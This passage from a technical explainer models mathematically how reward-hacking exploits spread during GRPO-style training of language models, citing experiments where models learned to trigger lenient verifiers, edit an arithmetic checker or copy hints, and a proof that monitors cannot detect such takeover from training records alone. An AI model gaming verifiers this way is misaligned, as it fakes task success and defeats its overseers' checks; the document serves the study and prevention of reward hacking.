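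If each behaviour's reward is fixed, the same equation holds for a reward gap of any size. Shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.001 shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the normalised advantages stay the same. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which limits this effect for very small gaps. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies the danger this poses in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, slight differences in a secondary reward supply all the variance, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. In its experiments, the division alone made the difference between a catastrophic result and a benign one.

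### When the verifier makes mistakes

Rad and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the verifier, the program that scores responses, is unreliable. Such a verifier passes correct answers with one probability, the true-positive rate, and incorrect answers with another, the false-positive rate. The first rate minus the second is Youden's index. If the two behaviours are answering correctly and answering incorrectly, this index is the reward gap Δ.

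Correct answers therefore take over if the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate, and incorrect answers take over if it is lower. If the rates are equal, the expected update is zero. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as the gap between the rates stays positive, verifier noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The replicator equation has the same threshold at a gap of zero.

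The effect on speed is more complicated, because noise also changes σ. The preprint estimates that a gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. A verifier that gets a random quarter of its verdicts wrong has that gap, and at even odds, learning is half as fast as with a perfect verifier. But for a problem that the model solves one time in a thousand, the large-group wait rises from 32 steps to about 440. A perfect verifier passes almost no attempts at such a problem, so σ is tiny and each success has a very large advantage. False positives raise σ, which removes that benefit.

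To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They computed the true result from unit tests, then flipped it at random with chosen error rates. Each run used groups of eight, no KL penalty and 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting with five random seeds. They measured accuracy on 594 other problems without adding noise to the test results, and the model started at 12.8%.

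| Reward gap | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The conference version of the paper adds a PPO test on grade-school mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from about 24% to 63–64% with positive gaps, stayed near 21–22% with a gap near zero, and fell to 1–3% with a negative gap.

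The speeds fit less well. If all problems were alike and the effective learning rate were the same in every run, the fall to 0.16% at a gap of −0.1 should have taken over a thousand times as long as the rise to 18.6% at a gap of 0.7, but both happened within 1,410 steps. One cause Rad and colleagues suggest is that the failing model may have written longer responses, and the software gave zero reward to any over the length limit. That would have made the true gap more negative than −0.1. Real problems also differ in difficulty, and training on one affects the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the sign of the gap, but not about the exact curve.

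The two settings with a gap of 0.3 offer a finer test. At an accuracy of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the law predicts that learning starts 2.3 times as fast in the first case. The measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points, respectively. The preprint connects this difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but at that stage the setting with only false positives is faster, because its errors eventually fall like $1/t^2$ instead of $1/t$.

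For a given gap, the law makes false positives more damaging than false negatives when accuracy is below one half, and less damaging when it is above. This might explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* finds that false negatives do more damage. In its experiments, which trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics, sampling more responses per prompt did not close the accuracy gap caused by verifier noise. This is evidence against the idea that compute can always make up for a poor verifier, but it's only an indirect test of "rate, not fate", which concerns longer training. Larger groups bring the update closer to the large-group law but don't remove the delay that the law predicts.

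### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random flips produce a steady false-positive rate, but real verifiers tend to repeat the same mistakes, which a model can learn to trigger. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error on sums with decimal numbers, where training with a perfect verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. The experiments mainly used DAPO, a close relative of GRPO.

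Random flips only delayed learning. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write Python-like code and then give an arbitrary number as the answer.

The gap at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted by keeping only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse. The two-behaviour law fails here because "answering incorrectly" includes both ordinary mistakes, which get no reward, and an exploit that the verifier always accepts. As the exploit spreads among the incorrect answers, their mean reward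 rises and the gap shrinks.

A consistent mistake need not lead to a takeover, though. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small coding models with GRPO on a standard set of problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Over 400 steps, the share of these false positives stayed flat in two models and declined in the third. One possible reason is that a wrong program that always passes earns the same reward as a correct one.

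### How fast a rare exploit grows

The early growth of an exploit depends on how often honest attempts pass. If they never pass and the exploit always does, the exploit follows the clean law, and its share $p$ initially grows at a rate proportional to $p^{3/2}$. An example would be a problem that is too hard for the model but has tests that are easy to tamper with.

In the coding example, honest attempts pass 80% of the time. Even with no exploit at all, some attempts pass and others fail, so σ starts at 0.4 instead of near zero. With a gap of 0.2, the law becomes

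$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \frac{2\eta \times 0.2}{0.4}\,p^2 = \eta\,p^2$$

while p is small. The wait is then about $1/(\eta p_0)$, the same dependence on the starting share as under the ordinary gradient. Normalisation makes the wait 2.5 times shorter but leaves the exponent at 2.

The table shows the wait in steps for an exploit that always passes, with η = 1 and large groups.

| Exploit's starting share | Honest attempts never pass | Honest attempts pass 1% of the time | Honest attempts pass 80% of the time |
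|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 11 | 106 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 62 | 1,010 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 520 | 10,013 |

The middle column shows that even a low honest pass rate affects how growth scales when the exploit is rarer still. The $p^{3/2}$ law holds only when the exploit produces most of the passes. When the exploit's share is well below the honest pass rate, most passes come from honest work, σ barely depends on p, and growth again scales as $p^2$.

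Part of the difference between the outer columns comes from the reward gap, which is 1 on the left and 0.2 on the right. To hold the gap fixed at 0.2, suppose honest attempts never pass and the exploit passes 20% of the time. From a start of 0.1%, the wait is then about 72 steps, compared with 1,010 in the coding example. The two cases would have the same curve under the ordinary gradient or the replicator equation.

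The coding example also gives a lopsided S-curve. The exploit takes about 12 steps to go from 10% to 50% and only 7 to go from 50% to 90%. As tampering replaces honest work, failures become rare and σ shrinks, so dividing by σ increases the advantages. Neither the replicator equation nor the ordinary gradient produces this asymmetry when rewards are steady.

### Small groups bring back the longer wait

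The large-group law assumes that the standard deviation within a group is close to σ. This fails when the exploit is so rare that most groups don't contain one. If only the exploit passes and its share $p$ is 0.1%, the law gives a sampled exploit an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 32. But in a group of eight with one exploit, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, so the advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, however rare the exploit is.

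Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the expected update for any group size. With a single logit and k passes among G responses, they show that the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is the group's own standard deviation. Averaging over the possible values of k gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

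If p is well below 1/G, groups with two or more exploits are very rare, and almost all of this sum comes from k = 1. The probability of one exploit is about Gp, so the sum is about

$$Gp \times \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The large-group law has $\sqrt{p}$ in its place. With one logit per behaviour, the log-odds rise at $2\eta$ times this amount, and the share of a rare exploit grows as

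$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx 2\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p^2.$$

The exponent is 2 again. The two approximations cross at p = 1/(G − 1), which is 14% for groups of eight. Below that share, a larger group shortens the wait only in proportion to the square root of its size.

If the exploit starts at 0.1% and η = 1, solving the equation with the full sum gives a wait of about 193 steps for groups of eight and 71 for groups of 64, compared with the large-group figure of 32. If the exploit starts at 0.01%, groups of eight need about 1,900 steps. Training on more prompts at once makes the average update less noisy but does not change these waits, because GRPO normalises each group separately.

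At a share of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no exploit. Every response in these groups fails, so they contribute nothing to the gradient, and Bay and Yearick call them silent. In a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each with its own logit, their formula predicted the fraction of silent groups almost perfectly throughout training. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation leaves out the shared parameters of a real network.

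Small groups matter less in the coding example, where growth is already quadratic. With groups of eight, a sampled exploit has an average advantage of 0.42 instead of 0.5, which lengthens the wait by about a fifth. In 21% of cases the other seven responses also pass, so the exploit gains nothing from being sampled.

When the exploit's share is 0.1%, about 83% of groups in this example contain both passing and failing responses but no exploit, so they still produce an update. In the two-behaviour model, these groups leave the exploit's share unchanged because the honest responses' advantages add up to zero. If each response has its own logit, the update can change the share. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses this case for rare correct answers and finds that an update can lower the probability of correct answers that were not sampled.

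A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. For a group of size G, its expected update is (G − 1)/G times the ordinary gradient, so it follows the ordinary curve with a slightly lower learning rate. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used groups of eight, the mean success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts after 150 steps was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO.

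### The three laws side by side

The replicator equation, the clean large-group law and the ordinary gradient all make the share grow in proportion to a power of p(1 − p). To compare their shapes, choose the learning rates so that all three have the same slope at the midpoint, s/4:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4^{\,n-1}\,s\,[p(1-p)]^n.$$

| Exponent n | Learning rule | Wait from 0.1% | Wait from 0.01% | 10–90 width |
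|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural policy gradient | 6.9/s | 9.2/s | 4.4/s |
| 3/2 | GRPO with clean rewards and large groups | 31.6/s | 100/s | 5.3/s |
| 2 | Ordinary softmax gradient | 253/s | 2,504/s | 6.6/s |

The widths differ by only about 50%, but the waits from 0.1% differ by a factor of 37. A plot that starts when the share reaches 10% would therefore look similar under all three laws.

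The ratio of the wait to the width does not depend on the learning rate. From a start of 0.1%, it is 1.6 for the replicator equation, 5.9 for the clean GRPO law and 38 for the ordinary gradient. In the coding example with large groups, however, GRPO's ratio is about 54, higher than both of the others. Honest failures keep σ high at first, which slows the exploit's start, and the exploit takes over quickly once those failures disappear.

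## Three or more competing behaviours

A model mostly fails when it starts training on hard problems, so a realistic contest has at least three behaviours. Suppose that 89.9% of responses fail and earn nothing, 10% are honest attempts with a mean reward of 0.8, and 0.1% are exploits that always earn 1. The expected reward starts at 0.081.

Under the replicator equation, each share is proportional to its starting value times an exponential of its reward:

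$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{\eta r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{\eta r_j t}}.$$

The ratio of any two shares depends only on those two behaviours' rewards, so the time at which one overtakes the other can be calculated separately for each pair. Honest work starts 8.99 times rarer than failure, but its reward is 0.8 higher, so it overtakes failure at t = ln(8.99)/(0.8η), or about 2.7/η. The exploit starts 100 times rarer than honest work, and its reward is 0.2 higher, so it overtakes honest work at t = ln(100)/(0.2η), or about 23/η.

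| Time, in units of 1/η | Failing | Honest | Exploit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.08 |
| 2.7 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.9% | 0.41 |
| 8.2 | 1.2% | 94.0% | 4.8% | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 |
| 23 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.90 |
| 35 | 0.0% | 8.4% | 91.6% | 0.98 |

Performance is good and fairly steady between the two takeovers, with an expected reward between 0.75 and 0.85 from about 6/η to 17.5/η. A developer who stopped training at 10/η would have a model that works honestly 93% of the time.

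The exploit's curve is no longer logistic. Its log-odds rise at 0.92η at first, when it competes mainly with failures, but at only 0.2η once honest responses dominate. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of the first few steps would put the exploit's midpoint at 7.5/η, a third of the actual time. The log ratio of exploits to honest responses avoids this problem because it rises at 0.2η throughout.

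### The best behaviour can lose ground

Under the ordinary softmax gradient, each logit moves at its behaviour's share times its advantage. At the start of the example,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{honest}}} = \eta\,\big[0.001 \times 0.919 - 0.1 \times 0.719\big] \approx -0.071\,\eta.$$

The exploit has the larger advantage, but honest work has a hundred times its share, so the exploit loses ground to honest work. With the average reward at 0.081, the exploit would need a share at least 78% as large as honest work's to gain on honest work from the start.

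To find out when the exploit starts to catch up, it helps to use a change of variables from Barzdukas and colleagues. They replace each logit with its reciprocal coordinate $v_i = e^{-z_i}$, which is large for a rare behaviour. Let Z be the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all behaviours, so that $p_i = 1/(v_i Z)$. Then

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -v_i\,\eta\,p_i\,(r_i-J) = -\frac{\eta}{Z}\,(r_i-J).$$

The share has cancelled. Subtracting the equations for two behaviours also removes J, which leaves

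$$v_i(t)-v_j(t) = v_i(0)-v_j(0)-(r_i-r_j)\,I(t), \qquad I(t)=\eta\int_0^t\frac{d\tau}{Z(\tau)}.$$

If the starting logits are the logarithms of the shares, the coordinates start at about 1.1 for failure, 10 for honest work and 1,000 for the exploit. The gap between the exploit and honest work starts at 990 and shrinks by 0.2 for each unit of I, so their coordinates become equal when I reaches 4,950. The coordinates of honest work and failure become equal when I is only 11. These values of I can be converted into training time using the fact that the product of the three coordinates is constant, which follows because the changes in the logits sum to zero.

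| Time, in units of 1/η | Failing | Exploit | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 0.1% | Training starts |
| 8.3 | 49.9% | 0.17% | Honest work overtakes failure |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.03% | |
| 10,000 | 0.007% | 0.003% | |
| 75,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | The exploit starts to gain on honest work |
| 289,000 | 0.02% | 50% | The exploit overtakes honest work |

The exploit's share rises briefly, because failing responses lose share to the other behaviours, and then falls to a fiftieth of its starting value. When nearly all responses are honest, honest work's logit rises at 0.8η times the failing share minus 0.2η times the exploit's share, while the exploit's logit rises at 0.2η times its own share. The exploit's share stops falling when these two rates are equal, which happens when the failing share is half the exploit's. The rates don't become equal until about time 75,000/η, because the failing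 share shrinks slowly under the ordinary gradient.

The failures account for almost all of the delay. Without them, and with exploits and honest responses still in the ratio 1 to 100, the exploit would overtake at 273/η. The delay also depends on honest attempts passing fairly often; if they never passed, the exploit would take over in under 600/η. With the other starting conditions fixed, the wait in the full example grows roughly as the inverse square of the exploit's starting share, so an exploit ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as long, compared with ten times as long when there are only two behaviours.

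GRPO with large groups and pass/fail rewards takes the model through the same mixtures, because it divides every logit's speed by the same standard deviation of the rewards. That standard deviation is 0.4 on the plateau, so the wait there is shorter by a factor of about 2.5. The natural policy gradient avoids the detour because it follows the replicator equation.

### How general the delay is

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a general version of this result for exact gradients, with one best output, one mediocre output that is better than the initial average, and any number of bad ones. If the best output starts out rare enough, its probability falls until the policy has almost entirely settled on the mediocre output. Giving the mediocre output the lowest possible reward instead can shorten the time to reach the best output by an arbitrarily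 large amount. In simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled, for longer when the best output started out rarer. When the mediocre output also earned −1, the best output's probability rose directly.

Shang and colleagues regard the stall as a problem because in their setting the designer wants the highest-reward output. If the highest-reward output is an exploit, the same stall protects the honest behaviour.

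Their theorem assumes that each output has its own independent features, and the result changes when outputs share parameters. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, training on the mediocre one also raises the probability of the best, and the delay may disappear. If their features point in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the best output. An exploit that uses many of the same skills as honest work could therefore spread much sooner than the worked example suggests.

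Shang and colleagues also looked for the effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. A partial reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, while an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only if the response satisfied both. When the model began noticeably better at one constraint, it could learn only that one under the partial reward but both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the starting probabilities were similar, both rewards tended to work. But in some cases with very unequal starting probabilities, the model quickly learned both constraints under the partial reward and failed to learn under the all-or-nothing reward. The starting probabilities therefore mattered in these runs but did not determine the outcome by themselves.

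A uniform start removes the handicap, because when all K options have the same share, the best one has the largest advantage and therefore the fastest-rising logit. Mei and colleagues prove that the best option's share never drops below 1/K from this start, and that with a learning rate of 2/5 the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most $5K^2/t$.

The detour through honest work in Geodesic's simulations also depended on the starting shares. With exact gradients, a model that began with equal shares of honest work and hacking went to the hacking solution. In the sampled runs, the first few draws mattered so much that runs from some of the same starting points had widely different policies after a fixed number of steps.

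This noise matters in the worked example too. At its lowest share, the exploit appears about once in 50,000 responses, so a run with 256 responses per update would sample it roughly once every 200 updates. The time of 289,000/η is the mean-field result and is a poor guide to when any single run would turn. An early lucky sample could also let a run skip most of the detour.

An exploit's share can also fall temporarily because the exploit earns little reward, as happened with tampering early in Wu and Tang's runs. In the worked example, the exploit's share falls even though it has the highest reward from the start. Measuring the exploit's mean reward while its share is falling would distinguish the two cases.

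### Ties

Many differences between behaviours do not affect the reward. Two correct programs may differ in style, or two responses may give the same answer for different reasons. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two equally rewarded behaviours stays constant. Under the ordinary gradient, if both earn the highest reward $r^*$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \eta\,(p_1-p_2)\,(r^*-J),$$

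so whichever is more common pulls further ahead for as long as some responses earn less.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove this in a few lines with reciprocal coordinates. Suppose behaviour 1 starts ahead, so that $v_1$ is smaller than $v_2$. Their rewards are equal, so the difference $c = v_2-v_1$ stays constant. Their common reward is above average, so $v_1$ keeps falling. The ratio of the shares is

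$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\frac{v_2}{v_1}=1+\frac{c}{v_1},$$

which therefore keeps rising.

Barzdukas and colleagues use the same coordinates to prove that behaviours with lower rewards disappear. The gap between a lower-rewarded behaviour's coordinate and the best behaviour's coordinate grows with I, so this part of the proof only needs to show that I has no upper limit. They argue by contradiction. If I stayed finite, Z could grow at most linearly with time, which would make I infinite.

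They leave open how lopsided a tie eventually becomes, but in this idealised model the answer follows from the constant product of the coordinates. The coordinates of all lower-rewarded behaviours grow without limit, so some other coordinate must shrink to zero to keep the product constant. Only the leader's coordinate can do so, because each tied rival's coordinate always exceeds it by a fixed amount. The leader therefore ends up with the entire share, however small its initial lead.

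Most of this can happen while the model is still learning the task. Suppose that 90% of responses fail at first, and that two kinds of successful response, which each earn a reward of 1, start at 6% and 4%. The replicator equation keeps the successes split 60 to 40. Under the ordinary gradient, the split is 69 to 31 when 50% of responses fail, 82 to 18 when 10% fail, and 92 to 8 when 1% fail.

An exactly even split has no expected drift, but random sampling moves the shares away from even. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with two equally rewarded actions at the same share ended at different mixtures. Large batches and a low learning rate reduced the spread. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse under GRPO in a small simulation with three correct answers. The total probability of a correct answer stayed high, but one answer displaced the other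 two even from a nearly uniform start. Once those two were too rare to be sampled, they did not recover.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives two biases towards correct responses that the original model already favours. These responses are more likely to gain probability, and when they do, the gain is proportional to their original probability. If every correct response gained in this proportion, their ratios would stay the same, as they do under the replicator equation, so only the first bias narrows the mixture.

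The choice of optimiser can reverse the result. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives the same drift for a single prompt with a separate logit for each response, but notes that it need not hold under Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a logit with small gradients can still take large steps. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts can then start behind the correct answer and overtake it, which is impossible under the plain gradient. Adam is common in language-model training, so the extreme waits of the worked example and the advantage of an early lead may not carry over.

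Geodesic applies the tie result to a model's motives. In their toy model, an "aligned" and a "misaligned" pattern of thinking succeed equally often on the training tasks, and a third pattern usually fails. Three runs that started with different mixtures of the first two patterns had indistinguishable success curves in training. The runs behaved differently on other tasks, and only the one that began with more of the aligned pattern generalised well. Geodesic presents the simulations as aids to intuition, not as evidence that language models behave this way.

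### Training a model that contains several policies

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that contain known behaviours to test selection among them. One experiment used Alice, who answers only questions labelled A, and Bob, who answers only those labelled B. The underlying questions were the same for both labels.

As training on the A questions raised Alice's share from about 0.5 to 1, accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 0.40 to 0. Accuracy on the B questions fell because the model now always responded as Alice, who refuses them. It could still answer them, since they were the same questions. Training on the B questions selected Bob instead, and accuracy rose on the B questions and fell on the A questions.

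The rise from 0.40 to 0.63 is smaller than the doubling expected from a simple mixture. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their evaluation, which always took the model's most likely next word. Always choosing the most likely word magnifies small imbalances between the characters, so the accuracy before training did not reflect an even mixture.

The result held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on the trained label and fell to zero on the other. It also did not depend on the names, as shown by another version in which the model reasoned in English under one policy and in Chinese under the other. Training on B questions, which only the Chinese-reasoning policy answered, raised the use of Chinese from 42% to 97% on those questions and from 40% to 95% on the A questions, although language was not part of the reward.

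The twenty-policy experiment used six labels, A to F. Each policy answered questions with three of the labels and refused the rest, which gives twenty combinations. Training used only the labels A, D and F, so only the policy ADF answered questions with all three. Of the other policies, nine answered questions with two of the training labels, nine with one, and one with none. ADF's share rose to 1, accuracy on its labels reached about 60%, and accuracy on the other three fell to zero.

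This supports the prediction that the highest-rewarded behaviour wins against many others, including nine with two-thirds of its reward. It does not test whether the best behaviour can first become less probable, because fine-tuning had spread the probability widely and ADF did not start out much less probable than a strong rival.

In a third experiment, two policies tied on reward. Each question had a year attached, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The fine-tuning data contained the policies in the proportions 80, 15 and 5. The first round of reinforcement learning used questions from 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer, so those two received the same reward. The 2025 policy reached 81%. Under the replicator equation, it could have reached at most 75% if it had started three times as common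 as the 2026 policy, as in the data. The higher figure is consistent with the widening gap that the ordinary gradient predicts, but it is weak evidence, since fine-tuning may not have reproduced the 3-to-1 ratio exactly. A second round, on questions from 2026, raised the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

### Correct, hacked and rejected responses

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, divide responses by outcome instead of by behaviour. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic verifier supplies the reward. A correct response does the task and passes the verifier, a hacked response passes without doing the task, and a rejected response fails. The three authors assume the verifier accepts every response that does the task.

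In the worked example, this division would split the honest attempts into correct responses, the 80% that pass, and rejected responses, the 20% that fail. Correct and hacked responses would then earn the same reward, 1.

Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the hacked share of accepted responses. The probability of a correct response is a(1 − q), which changes at the rate

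$$(1-q)\,\frac{da}{dt} - a\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

The first term is the gain from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss from the shift towards hacks. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever the loss exceeds the gain.

With one logit for each of the three classes, the tie equation becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \eta\,a\,(1-a)\,(2q-1).$$

Acceptance and the hacked share therefore rise together if hacks make up more than half of the accepted responses. Correctness can still improve for a while, because rejected responses are turning into correct ones as well as hacked ones. Working out both terms for this case shows that correctness falls once

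$$a > \frac{2-q}{2(1-q+q^2)}.$$

If 60% of accepted responses are hacked, correctness starts to fall when acceptance passes 92%. If 75% are hacked, it starts to fall when acceptance passes 77%. Early in training, correctness can therefore rise even when the hacked share is not falling.

For a policy with shared parameters, Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share grows if the sum of "hack bias" and "correctness-to-hack leakage" is positive. Hack bias is never negative and increases with the hacked share, because hacks contribute more to the gradient when they are common. Correctness-to-hack leakage is positive if the parameter change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. With three separate logits, hack bias is 2q and leakage is −1, which gives the threshold of one half.

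They tested this in a small artificial task in which they could compute every gradient exactly. The policy scored responses by their features, and the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of them. In their main setting, hack bias started at 4q and leakage at −1, so the initial threshold was a hacked share of 25%. When the hacked share started at 10%, acceptance and correctness both improved. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% correctness fell throughout. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could remove the decline or make it start much earlier. A minority of hacks can therefore grow when parameters are shared, and the starting shares alone do not predict whether it will.

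The language-model experiment trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong. Fine-tuning used 30% correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

If each class of response had its own logit, and correct and hacked responses had equal shares, neither would be expected to pull ahead. The result was probably one-sided because copying a hint is easier to do reliably than applying the rules. Honest attempts would then fail more often than copying, so copying would earn more on average even though correct and hacked responses earn the same reward. Shared parameters could also have favoured copying, since the same habit works on every prompt.

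A monitor cannot detect such a takeover from the training record without outside information about correctness. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are hacks. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so it produces the same record in both worlds, and a monitor with only that record cannot tell them apart.

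Their remedy is to audit some accepted responses for correctness and add an update that makes the detected hacks less likely. They remove the part of that update that would change how fast acceptance grows, so any reduction in hacks becomes an equal gain in correct responses. This guarantee holds for exact gradients and sufficiently informative audits. In the digit task, correctness on test prompts rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

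## What sets the midpoint and slope in language-model training

In the equations so far, each behaviour has its own logit. In a language model, the same parameters determine the probability of every response, so training on honest responses can also change how often the model cheats. The exploit's log-odds still follow a compact equation, but it has terms that the two-logit version lacks.

### The law for shared parameters

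Let θ stand for all the model's parameters. The exploit's share p, its mean reward $r_1$ and the honest behaviour's mean reward $r_2$ all depend on θ. The expected reward is $J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$, and the product rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla J = \Delta\,\nabla p + p\,\nabla r_1 + (1-p)\,\nabla r_2.$$

As in the two-logit case, $\nabla p = p(1-p)\nabla u$. Gradient ascent moves the parameters at the rate $\eta\nabla J$, and the log-odds then move at the rate $\nabla u\cdot\eta\nabla J$:

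$$\frac{du}{dt} = \eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta\,\lVert\nabla u\rVert^2 \;+\; \eta\,p\,\nabla u\cdot\nabla r_1 \;+\; \eta\,(1-p)\,\nabla u\cdot\nabla r_2.$$

The first term is selection between the behaviours. With one logit per behaviour, $\lVert\nabla u\rVert^2$ is 2 and the term reduces to the ordinary softmax law. In a network, this factor measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can shift the choice between cheating and honest work. If π(y) is the probability of response y, then

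$$\nabla u = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\ln\pi(y)\mid\text{exploit}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\ln\pi(y)\mid\text{honest}\right].$$

So $\nabla u$ is the average push on the parameters from an exploit minus the average push from an honest response. If the two are nearly the same, $\nabla u$ is small and the choice between exploit and honest response shifts slowly.

The other two terms appear because training also makes each behaviour better at earning reward. The term for the exploit's improvement has a factor of p, so it hardly matters while the exploit is rare, but the term for the honest behaviour's improvement has a factor of 1 − p and matters from the first step. With a share of 0.1% and a reward gap of 0.2, the selection term is $0.0002\,\eta\lVert\nabla u\rVert^2$. A slight overlap, positive or negative, between the parameter changes that improve honest work and those that make cheating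 more likely can outweigh it. A rare exploit's early rise or fall may therefore depend little on the reward it earns.

If the skill terms are small, the selection term alone determines the curve. Write K for $\eta\Delta\lVert\nabla u\rVert^2$. The midpoint comes when the accumulated gain in log-odds cancels the starting deficit, $\ln[(1-p_0)/p_0]$. Because the gain per step depends on the share, this happens when

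$$\int_0^{t_m} K\,dt = 2\,\big(|u_0| + \sinh|u_0|\big) \approx \frac{1}{p_0}$$

for a rare exploit. The slope at the midpoint is K/16. The midpoint thus depends on K over the whole wait, but the slope depends only on K at the end of it. A higher learning rate or greater sensitivity brings the takeover forward and makes it steeper, while a higher starting share only brings it forward.

### The starting share

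In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable checker, the starting share came from contaminated fine-tuning data. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the checker. About 190 of these (1.2%) passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this data, every model began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero, but several learned to exploit the checker within 100 steps. The hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

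They then fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheating examples. In all three small models they tested, hacking rose latest with 5%. The law predicts this order, but the result doesn't determine the exponent, because a lower start delays the midpoint under the replicator equation, GRPO and the ordinary gradient.

Llama-3.2-3B, the one model in both experiments, hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the large set, which was 1.2% contaminated, but about 80% of the time after the small sets. The 5% set contained 100 cheating examples, about half as many as the large set, so the proportion seems to matter more than the count. The model may also have learned less about solving tasks honestly from the smaller set, which would have left a larger reward gap between cheating and honest behaviour.

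Of eight models trained without any fine-tuning, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took up the exploit. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even after the contaminated fine-tuning. Its flat curve can't distinguish between three possible explanations, which are that its starting share was too low for the length of the run, that its sensitivity was low, or that its honest skill closed the reward gap.

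*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides a better test of the exponent. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers seeded 14 such patterns into the fine-tuning data at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% each. Before training, they calculated the expected number of rewarded exploits per step by multiplying each pattern's share by the judge's acceptance rate and by the 256 responses in a step.

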